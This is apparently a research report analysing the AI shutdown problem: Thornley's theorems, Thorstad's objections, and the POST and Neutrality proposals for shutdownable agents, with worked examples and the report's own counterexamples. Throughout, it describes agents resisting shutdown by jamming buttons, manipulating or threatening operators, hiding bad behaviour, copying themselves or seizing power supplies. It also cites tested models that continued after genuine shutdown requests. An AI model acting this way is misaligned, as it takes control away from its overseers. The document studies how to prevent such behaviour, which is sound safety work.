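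Agents with Armstrong's correcting term violate Option Set Independence. Suppose the correction makes shutdown worth as much as the best available alternative. If the only alternative is a plan worth 10, the agent is indifferent between that plan and shutdown. If a plan worth 20 is also available, shutdown becomes worth 20, and the agent now prefers it to the plan worth 10. Thornley thinks this approach has some promise, but he cites the failures that Soares and colleagues found in it.

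Impatient agents would escape the Third Theorem. Developers could train them with rewards that shrink over time, so that discovering a fact now earns more than discovering one later. But an agent with no patience at all would care only about the next timestep. Each action starts a new timestep, so an agent that acts many times a second would plan only a fraction of a second ahead. Thornley expects that people would see it as "flailing wildly". A little patience would make the agent more useful, but also willing to give something up to influence its button. Designers would then have to make sure that interfering always required the agent to give up more than it was willing to.

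The Second and Third Theorems assume completeness, but the First does not. An agent with only a few preferential gaps would still interfere with its shutdown button wherever it had a preference about shutdown. To prevent this, the gaps would have to cover every choice between a shorter and a longer trajectory, as they do in Thornley's later proposal, POST.

### Why a trained aversion may not be enough

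The most natural condition to violate is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with its button, giving it what Thornley calls a "terminal reason" to leave the button alone. Such an agent would also violate Pareto Indifference if it disliked interference for its own sake, since two trajectories can have the same utilities and shutdown time even when only one involves interference.

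Thornley's first worry is that the aversion would be too narrow. Suppose engineers give an agent a lower reward whenever it blocks a person's way to the shutdown button, until it reliably lets the person through. The agent could still prevent a press by hiding bad behaviour, making promises or threats, offering misleading arguments, getting other agents to block the button, building a decoy or making copies of itself that ignore the button. Even if the engineers trained against each of these methods, the agent might learn to avoid only those.

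An agent with such a list would behave just like one with a general aversion until it found a method that was not on the list. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell whether training has produced the list or the general aversion. He thinks the list is a real possibility because there seems to be no simple rule for what counts as manipulation. For example, Soares and colleagues describe an agent that reassures its programmers by taking extra care over safety, which makes them less likely to press the shutdown button but doesn't manipulate them.

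The aversion might also be too weak. Suppose it takes more than 60 extra facts to overcome the agent's dislike of interfering, and no training exercise offers more than 40. The agent would pass every test. Later, it might find that it could discover another 101 facts by staying on, and the aversion would not stop it from interfering.

The Third Theorem makes both worries more serious. A patient agent might put a lot of effort into finding a way to interfere that its training didn't cover, and it might treat having to overcome its own aversion as just another drawback to weigh. Thornley still thinks developers should try to train such an aversion, but he doesn't think it can give them "any real assurance of shutdownability" by itself.

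A trained aversion could be both general and strong, but the engineers would have trouble telling whether it was. The argument is about that uncertainty, and it doesn't show that trained aversions usually fail.

### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad's main objection to the First Theorem is that it describes only an agent's unconditional preference. An agent might prefer to stay on as long as nobody has asked it to shut down, and prefer to shut down once somebody has. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but once Thorstad has asked, it prefers to drop it.

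He therefore adds to Thornley's model an earlier step in which a person may send the agent a shutdown request. The request changes two things.

The first is the agent's beliefs. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on could lead to disaster. Suppose the parcel sorter values a disaster at −1,000. If the request raises its estimate of the chance of disaster from zero to 1 per cent, carrying on is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1. Shutdown is worth 2, so the agent now prefers it. The robot in the off-switch game defers by the same reasoning.

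The agent in this example can still satisfy all six of Thornley's conditions. Its preference has reversed, so the second half of the First Theorem applies, and it will choose Cause. Thornley would call it shutdown-seeking, but seeking shutdown seems harmless when people have just asked it to shut down.

But the example depends on what the agent cares about. If the parcel sorter cares only about batches, a disaster is no worse for it than a day with no sorting, and carrying on is worth more than 2 until the chance of disaster reaches 80 per cent. A request that would easily persuade the first agent might make no difference to this one.

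The second change is to the agent's history. An agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between a history in which it complied with a shutdown request and one in which it resisted. If it is not indifferent, it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and the First Theorem does not apply to it.

Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show that an agent would ignore an urgent request. But the theorem also applies to agents that have received one, because the probabilities in Thornley's lotteries are the agent's current beliefs and the trajectories include everything that has happened so far. If an agent still prefers to stay on after a request, and doesn't mind resisting, the theorem shows that it will choose Prevent. The disagreement is therefore about how likely such agents are, which the theorem can't settle.

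*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models an agent that chooses both what to do about a task and whether to shut down, where the value of shutting down doesn't depend on the task. Suppose the possible results of the task range in value from 0 to 10. To ensure that the agent never blocks a shutdown people want, designers would have to make it value shutting down over 10 points more than staying on. To ensure that it never causes a shutdown they don't want, they would have to make it value staying on over 10 points more than shutting down, so no fixed pair of values can do both. An agent that gets a bonus of more than 10 for doing whichever people ask meets both demands.

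This supports Thorstad's point that a preference about shutdown should depend on the request. But the paper describes how an agent might fail to learn such a preference from examples of human choices. If the examples don't record whether people wanted a shutdown, the agent will learn to prefer whichever option people chose more often. It will then either resist shutdown or seek it, regardless of what people ask for. If the examples do record this but there are too few, the agent may comply in some situations and not in others. The bonus also has to grow with the number of tasks. For three tasks worth up to 10 each, it would have to be more than 30.

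### What each side establishes

Thornley does not rely on agents to respect human wishes, on the grounds that nobody knows how to make sure they will. Thorstad replies that this is far from a reason to expect an agent to cause an existential catastrophe after people have emphatically warned it not to. He compares such an agent to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but "will not eat me". He also argues that developers need to train a special aversion to button manipulation only if their agents would otherwise cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. Anyone who uses the theorems to argue for existential risk must therefore also defend assumptions about how little agents will understand or care about what people want.

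That seems right as a criticism of the argument for existential risk, but it is less effective against Thornley's claim that people can't yet be sure an agent is shutdownable. An agent could be very likely to comply with an urgent request even if its developers had no way to verify that it would.

Thorstad also considers only shutdowns that would avert an existential catastrophe, while Thornley's problem includes routine ones. A request to shut down to save electricity or install a newer version gives the agent little reason to expect a disaster, so the agent will comply only if it cares about the request itself. In Thorstad's model, the request also comes before the agent has a chance to interfere. But an agent that didn't care what people wanted could disable its button before anyone made the request.

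Current AI models mostly stop when told to. But Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that none of the seven models they tested complied every time. Some verified that a request was genuine and still carried on, citing unfinished work.

Thornley's theorems leave open the possibility of an agent that violates one of their conditions and reliably shuts down. Some readers take the theorems to show more than they do. *The Law of Stop (2026)*, a legal paper on the governance of AI agents, treats them and related results as showing that nothing inside an agent can guarantee that it will stop. It concludes that regulators should turn to permissions and external controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Those controls may well be worth having while nobody can verify an agent's preferences.

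## Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's own proposal is to give up Completeness. In his 2025 paper, he suggests training agents to have a preferential gap between every two trajectories of different lengths. He calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, and it has two parts:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that have the same length.
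2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories that have different lengths.

Suppose training goes badly and produces an agent that wants only paperclips. If the agent satisfies POST, it prefers making five paperclips in two timesteps to making four in two timesteps. But it has no preference between making four paperclips in two timesteps and making a million in three. Thornley tests POST on this agent because he wants POST to keep an agent shutdownable almost regardless of its goals.

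Thornley describes POST as a third line of defence, after training agents to do what people want and training them to dislike resisting shutdown. He expects POST to be easier to train because it is a simple condition that refers only to the length of a trajectory, while the other two aims depend on complicated human preferences.

POST may not seem to stop an agent from resisting shutdown. Under Thornley's definition, an agent that lacks a preference between two options chooses between them at random. If allowing shutdown led to a short trajectory and resisting it to a long one, the agent would sometimes resist. Thornley answers that capable agents are never certain what will happen, so they choose between lotteries, where POST has a different effect.

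### From trajectories to lotteries

Two lotteries are "same-length" if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory-lengths, even if the probabilities differ. Suppose an agent has a 0.99 chance of shutting down at timestep 1 and a 0.01 chance of shutting down at timestep 2 if it allows shutdown, and that resisting reverses these probabilities. Allowing and resisting are then same-length lotteries, even though resisting makes the longer trajectory much more likely.

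Lotteries are "different-length" if they have no trajectory-lengths in common, and "part-shared-length" if they have some but not all in common. For example, a lottery that always ends at timestep 1 and one that may end at timestep 1 or 2 are part-shared-length.

Thornley argues that a competent agent always chooses between same-length lotteries. Suppose an agent believed that some action would make a certain trajectory-length impossible. After taking that action, it would give that length a probability of zero, and if it updates by conditionalization, no later evidence could raise that probability. It might also accept a bet in which it would lose everything if its trajectory had that length and gain nothing otherwise. Thornley concludes that such an agent would not be competent. This argument is about the agent's beliefs, so it applies whether or not the agent satisfies POST.

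The parcel-sorting agent in the earlier example could spend the time it takes to sort one batch on jamming its shutdown button. If it gave a noon shutdown zero probability after that, its options would be part-shared-length lotteries. Thornley's conditions give an agent no preference between such lotteries, so it would jam the button some of the time. But if it gave the jam even a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, it would reliably leave the button alone. Designers would therefore have to ensure the agent never rounds a tiny probability down to zero.

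The version of POST for lotteries is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries, or POSL. Thornley thinks developers could train agents to satisfy it directly, but he also derives it from POST and three other conditions:

- Negative Dominance: if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it prefers some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y.
- Acyclicity: the agent's preferences never form a circle, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.
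- Non-Arbitrariness: if the agent has a preference between any two part-shared-length lotteries, it also has preferences in the cases where one would expect them most. More exactly, there is some positive probability ε such that the agent prefers F to G whenever F gives it a trajectory it prefers with probability at least 1 − ε, and never gives it one that it likes less.

Here F and G are "prospects", which are lotteries that also specify which trajectory the agent gets in each possible state of the world.

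The proof for different-length lotteries needs only POST and Negative Dominance. If X and Y have no trajectory-length in common, POST implies that the agent has no preference between any possible trajectory of X and any possible trajectory of Y. Negative Dominance then implies that the agent has no preference between X and Y.

Part-shared-length lotteries are harder. Thornley shows that a seemingly good reason for an agent that satisfies POST to prefer some of them to others leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose the agent wants to earn money for its user. Prospect A always earns $3 in a trajectory of length 1. Prospect B earns $2 in a trajectory of length 1 in two of three equally likely states, and $5 in a trajectory of length 2 in the third. The agent prefers A's trajectory in the first two states and has no preference in the third, so it might be expected to choose A. In the table, the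 number in brackets is the trajectory-length.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | $3 (1) | $2 (1) | $1 (1) | $3 (2) | $5 (1) | $4 (1) |
| State 2 | $3 (1) | $2 (1) | $4 (2) | $3 (2) | $2 (2) | $4 (1) |
| State 3 | $3 (1) | $5 (2) | $4 (2) | $3 (2) | $2 (2) | $1 (2) |

Each prospect yields more than the next in two states, where their lengths match, and differs from it in length in the remaining state. F compares with A in the same way. Suppose ε is at least one third and the agent has a preference between some pair of part-shared-length lotteries. Non-Arbitrariness then implies that it prefers each prospect to the one after it, and also prefers F to A. This violates Acyclicity, so the agent can't have any preference between part-shared-length lotteries. For smaller ε, the proof needs more states and trajectories.

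POSL still allows two of these six preferences. B and C can both have length 1 or 2, and B earns more at each length, so the agent can prefer B. It can prefer E to F for the same reason. The other four are between lotteries whose possible lengths only partly overlap.

Non-Arbitrariness seems the least secure of the three conditions. An agent could violate it by preferring A to B while lacking one of the other preferences in the circle. That would be odd, but training might produce such an agent. Developers may therefore need to train for POSL directly.

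### The rule against costly shifts

Thornley's next condition is "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts", or ILPACS. An agent that satisfies it and lacks a preference between several lotteries will prefer not to give anything up to shift probability between them. In Thornley's example, an ice cream shop gives a customer a free ice cream and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. The customer has no preference between any of the flavours, and the server offers to bias the wheel toward a flavour of the customer's choice for a dollar. The customer should refuse, since the dollar would only make some flavours more likely than others.

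He gives two more reasons to expect a competent agent to follow the rule. First, suppose the customer can choose a flavour directly on Mondays but has to use the wheel on Tuesdays. A customer who violated the rule might be willing to spin the wheel on Monday but pay to bias it on Tuesday, which makes little sense. Second, training should discourage violations. If a robot fetching coffee picks at random between two identical cups, its user won't mind. If it bribes the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely, it wastes the user's money, and developers will train it not to.

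The argument from training assumes that when an agent chooses at random between options, its user has no preference between them either. This may not be true when the options are trajectories of different lengths. A user will often want the longer trajectory because the agent gets more done, so ordinary training could reward the agent for giving something up to make that trajectory more likely. Developers who wanted a neutral agent would have to avoid rewarding this behavior.

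In the precise version of the rule, lottery X consists of parts X₁, X₂ and so on, and lottery Y consists of the same number of parts, Y₁, Y₂ and so on. Every part has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, but a part of X and the matching part of Y can have different probabilities. By ILPACS, the agent prefers X to Y if:

- it lacks a preference between any two parts of X,
- it weakly prefers each part of X to the matching part of Y, and
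- it prefers at least one part of X to the matching part of Y.

Thornley uses this rule to derive Neutrality, the condition that the agent never accepts a less preferred outcome in order to shift probability between trajectory-lengths. More exactly, let X and Y be same-length lotteries. If an agent that satisfies Neutrality weakly prefers X to Y given each possible trajectory-length, and strictly prefers X to Y given at least one, it always chooses X.

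The proof divides the lotteries X and Y by trajectory-length. Let X₁ be what X gives the agent if its trajectory has the shortest possible length, X₂ what X gives it at the next shortest length, and so on, with the parts of Y defined in the same way. The parts of X all have different lengths, so by POSL the agent lacks a preference between any two of them. The other two requirements of ILPACS follow from the definition of Neutrality. The agent therefore prefers X to Y.

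### A clash between ILPACS and Neutrality

ILPACS, as stated in the July 2026 revision of Thornley's paper, is too strong. It also applies when different parts of a lottery share a trajectory-length, and in some of those cases it contradicts Neutrality. The following counterexample and the repair are this report's own calculations and do not appear in Thornley's paper.

Let X₁ be a lottery with an equal chance of a trajectory of length 1 with utility 0 and a trajectory of length 2 with utility b. Let X₂ be a trajectory of length 1 with utility 10. Finally, let Y₁ be the same as X₁, except that the utility of 0 falls to −1. Now compare these two lotteries:

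X = 0.9X₁ + 0.1X₂

Y = 0.1Y₁ + 0.9X₂

X₁ and X₂ are part-shared-length lotteries, so by POSL the agent has no preference between them. It prefers X₁ to Y₁, because Y₁ is the same except that one outcome is worse. Moving from X to Y therefore shifts probability between parts the agent has no preference between, and makes one of those parts worse. By ILPACS, the agent prefers X to Y.

To apply Neutrality, one has to work out the average utility at each length. At length 1, the averages are:

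- For X: (0.45 × 0 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.55 ≈ 1.8
- For Y: (0.05 × (−1) + 0.9 × 10) / 0.95 ≈ 9.4

At length 2, both lotteries have utility b. Y is therefore better at length 1 and equally good at length 2, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Y. No agent can reliably choose X over Y and also Y over X. Since POSL and ILPACS together imply Neutrality, an agent with these utilities can't satisfy both.

The problem is that moving probability from X₁ to X₂ shifts it between trajectory lengths and also improves what the agent can expect if its trajectory has length 1.

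The repair is to apply ILPACS only when no two parts of X share a trajectory-length. This excludes the counterexample, because X₁ and X₂ can both have length 1. The proof of Neutrality still works, since it gives each trajectory-length its own part. Thornley's ice cream example doesn't support the unrestricted rule, because the flavours on the wheel don't overlap.

The repaired rule is also consistent with POSL and Neutrality. Suppose an agent ranks same-length lotteries by adding up their expected utilities at each length, as under Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, and has no other preferences. If the parts of X have no trajectory-length in common, X's total is the sum of its parts' totals. When each part is at least as good as the matching part of Y and one is better, X has the higher total, so the agent prefers X, as the repaired rule requires.

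In unpublished work that Thornley describes in a footnote, Sami Petersen derives Neutrality another way. His rule compares two lotteries within each class of trajectories with no preferential gaps between them. If an agent satisfies POST and has no gaps between trajectories of the same length, each class contains the trajectories of a single length. The classes can't overlap, so the problem with ILPACS doesn't arise.

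Averaging within each length also leads neutral agents to violate Independence. In an example of Thornley's, lottery X produces a total of 1 paperclip at length 1 or 6 at length 2, while lottery Y produces 1 at length 1 or 5 at length 2. X has a 0.2 chance of length 2, and Y has a 0.8 chance. A neutral agent prefers X. Suppose each lottery is then mixed, in equal proportions, with a trajectory of length 2 that produces only 1 paperclip. X's average at length 2 falls to about 1.8 and Y's to about 2.8. X's average falls further because X had a lower chance of length 2. The agent now prefers the mixture that contains Y.

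### Allowing shutdown when resisting has a higher expectation

Thornley illustrates Neutrality with the paperclip agent, which can either allow shutdown or give up one paperclip at the first timestep to make an early shutdown less likely. The numbers are the same as in the earlier example, where blocking the button had the higher expected total.

| | Chance of length 1 | Paperclips at length 1 | Chance of length 2 | Paperclips at length 2 | Expected paperclips |
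|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent reliably allows shutdown, because at either trajectory length it makes one more paperclip by allowing shutdown than by resisting. It may know that resisting would probably give it a longer trajectory, but it has no preference for a longer one.

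Even if the agent could make a million paperclips at the second timestep, whichever option it chose, it would still not give up one paperclip to raise its chance of reaching that timestep from 0.1 to 0.9.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) includes a similar choice in a test for language models. A model has to summarise a legal case. It has a 65 per cent chance of shutting down after 60,000 timesteps, when its summary would score 3 out of 10, and a 35 per cent chance of shutting down after 110,000, when it would score 9. The model can write a script that raises the chance of the longer run to 75 per cent, but the time spent writing it lowers the scores to 1 and 7. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50. A neutral model would not write it, because it would lose 2 points at either length.

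### The tax-dodger objection

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to a man who argues himself out of paying his taxes. The man reasons that he will wish he had kept his money whether or not he is jailed for nonpayment, so he decides not to pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad thinks a neutral agent makes a similar mistake when it ignores that it could extend its own life and achieve more.

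Thornley discusses a similar case from the philosopher James M. Joyce. A shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether or not the windshield ends up smashed, the driver would prefer not to have paid. It still makes sense to pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely, and the driver would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windshield. Thornley replies that an agent that satisfies POST has no such preference between trajectories of different lengths. In the paperclip example, it does not prefer making two paperclips in a longer trajectory to making one in a shorter trajectory, so it has no reason to give anything up to make the longer one more likely.

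This answers the charge of faulty reasoning, because the agent chooses correctly given its own preferences. But Thorstad also doubts that people should want an agent to have those preferences. Its users may well care whether it runs long enough to do more for them, even if the agent doesn't.

### When resisting shutdown is costly

In the First Theorem, an agent loses nothing by interfering with the shutdown button, so it might choose Prevent even if it has no preference about shutdown. Neutrality gives the agent a reason to choose Leave if interfering would make it lose anything, however little.

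Thornley calls the premise he needs "Resisting Shutdown is Costly", or ReSIC. It is true in a situation if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is an available way of allowing it that meets three conditions:

1. The two options are same-length lotteries.
2. The agent weakly prefers allowing shutdown given each possible trajectory-length.
3. The agent prefers allowing shutdown given at least one of those lengths.

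Neutrality covers choices between two options, but agents usually have more. Thornley therefore adds Maximality, which requires the agent to reject any option if it prefers another available one, and to choose at random among the options that remain.

For any way of resisting shutdown, ReSIC implies that there is a way of allowing shutdown that is better at one or more trajectory-lengths and no worse at any. By Neutrality, the agent prefers to allow shutdown in that way. By Maximality, it never chooses to resist while that option is available, whatever other options it has. A neutral agent therefore never resists shutdown in a situation where ReSIC is true. A parallel argument shows that it never seeks shutdown when seeking it is costly.

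Thornley expects ReSIC to be true in almost all situations. Resisting shutdown always takes some time, energy or computing power, and an agent could almost always use those resources to pursue its goals more directly. The agent must not value resisting shutdown for its own sake, but it can have almost any other preferences between trajectories of the same length.

As in Holtman's simulations, the result depends on interference having some disadvantage for the agent. Exceptions to ReSIC matter because a neutral agent would interfere with its button if doing so helped it at every trajectory-length.

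### Blocking the button by accident

Suppose the paperclip agent builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The factory prevents anyone from pressing the button, but the agent has used no extra resources to prevent it. If building the factory counts as resisting shutdown, ReSIC is false, because no other plan would produce more paperclips.

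Thornley doesn't consider this a serious obstacle, because if the button had been somewhere else, the agent would have left it alone. He recommends giving people several ways to shut the agent down, so that the agent is extremely unlikely to block all of them by chance.

This is a good solution when the agent blocks a shutdown mechanism only by chance. It is less reassuring when the agent wants something that people also need in order to shut it down. The agent might take over its power supply to get more electricity, or copy itself to other servers because more copies can make more paperclips. If these steps helped at every trajectory-length, Neutrality would not discourage them, and the agent might make several shutdown mechanisms useless at once without trying to avoid shutdown.

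### Survival as evidence of power

ReSIC can also be false because of what an agent would learn from surviving. Thornley changes the paperclip example so that an agent that resists and reaches the second timestep expects to make 10 paperclips there instead of 2, because it treats its survival as evidence that it is powerful.

Allowing shutdown is still better at length 1, by 1 paperclip to 0, but resisting is now better at length 2, by 10 to 3. Neutrality therefore doesn't settle the choice, and Thornley accepts that the agent may resist. Under Neutrality+, the agent would reliably resist if a paperclip counted equally at both lengths, because the totals are 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown.

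Thornley gives several reasons to expect little trouble from such cases. Surviving after allowing shutdown is also good news for the agent, because it suggests that people will let it pursue its goals. He expects this evidence to matter more, since agents will probably be less certain about people than about their own power. Both kinds of evidence also become less important as the agent learns more, while resisting continues to use up resources.

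He also argues that an agent looking for evidence of its power would make only a feeble attempt to resist, because surviving after a feeble attempt is stronger evidence of power than surviving after a determined one. In his example, a feeble attempt raises the chance of reaching the second timestep only from 0.1 to 0.1001, but an agent that gets there expects to make 11 paperclips instead of 10. Neither attempt produces any paperclips at the first timestep, so by Neutrality the agent prefers the feeble one.

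A calculation that Thornley doesn't make supports his conclusion. In the changed example, the agent has a 0.9 chance of surviving if it resists, and expects to make 10 paperclips if it survives. Before it acts, it must therefore believe that it could make at least 0.9 × 10 = 9 paperclips, on average, if it got the chance. Suppose that its chance of surviving after allowing shutdown doesn't depend on how powerful it is. Then, if it allows shutdown and survives anyway, it should expect to make at least 9 paperclips at the second timestep, on top of the 1 it has already made. Allowing shutdown is then at least as good as resisting at length 2 and better at length 1, so the agent allows it.

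If an attempt to resist shutdown is likely to succeed, its success gives the agent little new information. But the problem returns if people tend to shut down powerful agents and leave weak ones running. An agent that didn't resist and was left running would then have evidence that it was weak, so it might expect to make more paperclips by resisting.

People can also give agents more reason not to resist shutdown. Thornley suggests training agents to dislike resisting, since even a weak and patchy aversion would discourage it in some situations. He also suggests that people could pledge to stop supporting or trading with any agent they catch resisting.

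### Newly built agents

A neutral agent might build other agents just to get more work done, and those agents might resist shutdown. Thornley concedes in an online comment that POST by itself does not rule this out. An agent that satisfies POST will build new agents if doing so looks good enough at every trajectory-length.

He replies that an agent can easily copy itself, and that perfect copies of a neutral agent are also neutral. To build an equally capable agent that wasn't neutral, it would probably have to set up a training process, and would then face its own problem of getting the new agent to do what it wanted. He adds that a neutral agent won't give up anything to hide its work in order to avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice what it was doing and could intervene.

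The point about copying doesn't cover simpler programs, such as the construction software that ignored the shutdown button in the 2015 paper. Designers could give a neutral agent a strong preference against leaving machines running when it shuts down. The 2015 correction would have cancelled that preference, but POST allows it because it is between trajectories of the same length. Designers would still have to train the preference successfully, and Thornley wants POST to keep agents shutdownable even when training gives them the wrong goals.

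## What neutrality allows and what it costs

Neutrality settles a choice only when one option is at least as good as the other at every trajectory-length. Most investments don't meet this condition, because they do worse than the alternative if the agent shuts down early and better if it doesn't. Thornley gives the example of an agent that wants to raise its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second (Exploit), or nothing at the first and $3 at the second (Invest). Either way, it has a 1 per cent chance of shutting down after the first timestep.

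| | Total at length 1 (1 per cent) | Total at length 2 (99 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | $1 | $1 |
| Invest | $0 | $3 |

The user would presumably want the agent to invest. But Exploit is better at length 1 and Invest is better at length 2, so Neutrality allows either. To get the agent to invest reliably, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. An agent that satisfies it is "neutral+".

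### Putting every length on one scale

The derivation starts with choices between lotteries whose trajectories all have the same length. Thornley assumes the agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in these choices. This is compatible with POST, which requires gaps only between trajectories of different lengths. A utility function u₁ then represents the agent's preferences among trajectories of length 1, u₂ represents its preferences among those of length 2, and so on.

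Each function has its own unit, so nothing yet determines whether a dollar at length 1 counts for as much as a dollar at length 2. To compare them, Thornley adapts an idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey and calls the result the Ramsey Yardstick. Take a better and a worse outcome of length l, Xₗ and Yₗ, and a better and a worse outcome of length m, Xₘ and Yₘ. The difference in utility is the same at both lengths if and only if the agent is indifferent between these two gambles:

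½Xₗ + ½Yₘ and ½Yₗ + ½Xₘ

The first gamble gives the better outcome at length l and the second gives it at length m.

Suppose designers want a dollar to count equally at lengths 1 and 2. They could train the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries, Early and Late, each with an equal chance of either length. Early pays $1 only at length 1, and Late pays $1 only at length 2. The designers would have to train the agent to choose between the two at random. They would also have to train it to choose any improved version of one over the other every time, such as a version of Early that pays $2, because an agent that chooses randomly between the original lotteries might have a preferential gap instead of being indifferent.

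In an appendix, Thornley proves that if an agent is indifferent between one pair of lotteries that sets the scale for two lengths, and satisfies the other conditions, it will follow the Yardstick for every pair of outcomes at those lengths.

Neutrality+ can now compare totals. Let X and Y be same-length lotteries with a finite number of possible lengths. X₁ is what X gives the agent if its trajectory has length 1, X₂ is what X gives it at length 2, and so on. A neutral+ agent always chooses X over Y if

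u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + …

If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, Invest totals 0 + 3 = 3 and Exploit totals 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Besides Neutrality and the Yardstick, the proof uses Transitivity and a weak form of Independence called Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries (IBIL), which is different from the First Theorem's condition of almost the same name. For any two lotteries X and Y that match in the probability they give each trajectory-length, under IBIL the agent is indifferent between X and Y if and only if it is indifferent between pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z, where Z is any lottery and p is above zero.

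The choice between Invest and Exploit shows how the proof works:

1. Let A be a lottery with an equal chance of each length that pays nothing at length 1 and $2.50 at length 2. Invest is as good as A at length 1 and better at length 2, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest to A.
2. Let B be the same as A, except that a dollar has moved from length 2 to length 1. B therefore pays $1 at length 1 and $1.50 at length 2. By the Yardstick, the agent is indifferent between A and B.
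3. B is as good as Exploit at length 1 and better at length 2, so by Neutrality the agent prefers B to Exploit.
4. By Transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

With more than two lengths, the proof may require several transfers of utility, each between two lengths. The Yardstick implies that the agent is indifferent to the change in the part of the lottery involving those two lengths, and IBIL extends this indifference to the whole lottery. If X has a higher total than Y, its surplus at some lengths is large enough to cover its shortfall at all the lengths where Y is better.

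Neutrality+ leaves no preferential gaps between same-length lotteries. If competent agents only ever choose between such lotteries, as Thornley argues, a neutral+ agent in use will behave as if its preferences were complete. Developers create the agent's gaps during training by offering it choices between trajectories of different lengths. The gaps then affect its behavior indirectly, by leading it to ignore how likely each length is.

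### Where IBIL fails

As printed in the January 2026 version of Thornley's paper, IBIL contradicts the condition it helps to prove. ILPACS, the rule against costly shifts, has a similar flaw. The counterexample, repair and consistency check below are this report's own calculations.

Let X give an equal chance of a trajectory of length 1 with utility 1 and a trajectory of length 2 with utility 0. Let Y be the same with the utilities swapped. By the Yardstick, the agent is indifferent between X and Y. Now mix each in equal proportions with Z, a trajectory of length 1 with utility 0.

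| | Average at length 1 | Average at length 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½X + ½Z | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| ½Y + ½Z | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third row has an average of 1/3 because, at length 1, the mixture has a ¼ chance of utility 1 and a ½ chance of utility 0. By IBIL, the agent should be indifferent between the two mixtures, but by Neutrality+ it should prefer the second. IBIL and the other conditions together imply Neutrality+, so no agent with these utilities can satisfy them all.

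The problem is that Z lowers the agent's utility at length 1 without changing its utility at length 2. This makes X worse, because all of X's utility is at length 1, but it doesn't make Y worse.

IBIL is safe if Z shares no trajectory-length with X or Y, and the proof of Neutrality+ needs it only in such cases. When the proof moves utility between two lengths, X and Y are the part of the lottery with those two lengths, before and after the move, and Z is the part with all the other lengths. Thornley's appendix on the Yardstick also needs the case where Z has the same lengths as X and Y in the same proportions. That case is safe too, because Z then dilutes every length equally. The repaired IBIL should therefore cover only these two cases.

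One agent that satisfies all the repaired conditions is enough to show that they are consistent. Suppose an agent ranks same-length lotteries by their totals and has a preferential gap between any two lotteries that are not same-length.

- **Neutrality:** a lottery that is better at one length and no worse at any other has a higher total.
- **The Ramsey Yardstick:** the two gambles have equal totals exactly when the differences in utility are equal.
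- **Transitivity:** the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another only if they are same-length, and it ranks those by a single number.
- **The repaired IBIL:** if Z has no lengths in common with X and Y, mixing adds the same amount to both totals. If Z has the same lengths in the same proportions, mixing multiplies the difference between the totals by p. In both cases, equal totals stay equal and unequal totals stay unequal.

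This agent, which also satisfied the repaired ILPACS, satisfies POST and POSL. It also satisfies the three conditions that Thornley used to derive POSL. Negative Dominance holds because a lottery can have a higher total only if it gives a better outcome at some length. Acyclicity holds because a ranking by totals has no cycles. Non-Arbitrariness holds because it applies only to agents with preferences between part-shared-length lotteries, and this agent has none.

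### Ignoring the chance of shutdown

An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility at each length by the probability of that length, given the option it is considering. A neutral+ agent leaves out the probabilities. It therefore behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect how likely each length is. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that nothing they do will change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would save for the future if death seemed unlikely to come soon, but wouldn't try to stay alive.

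As under utility indifference, the agent's beliefs can stay accurate. It can know that jamming its shutdown button would work and still not care.

The one-day car factory makes it possible to compare this design with the earlier ones. Counting a unit of profit equally at both lengths gives these totals:

| Plan | Profit if the factory closes at noon | Profit if it runs all day | Expected profit | Neutrality+ total |
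|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Lobby the operators not to press | 9 | 19 | 18 | 28 |
| Build a faster assembly line | 4 | 24 | 14 | 28 |

The neutral+ agent works normally. It doesn't lobby, and unlike the agents based on indifference, it doesn't build a line it may never use. It would also repair the emergency brake if training had given it the preferences in the shutdown function. The repair loses 1 unit at each length but prevents a loss of about 1,000 if the factory closes at noon.

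Because the agent counts profit equally at both lengths, it acts as if there is a 0.5 probability that the button will be pressed at noon. Designers can change this probability by weighting profit differently at each length. For example, to make the agent treat one length as half as likely as another, they can count $1 at the first length as much as 50 cents at the second.

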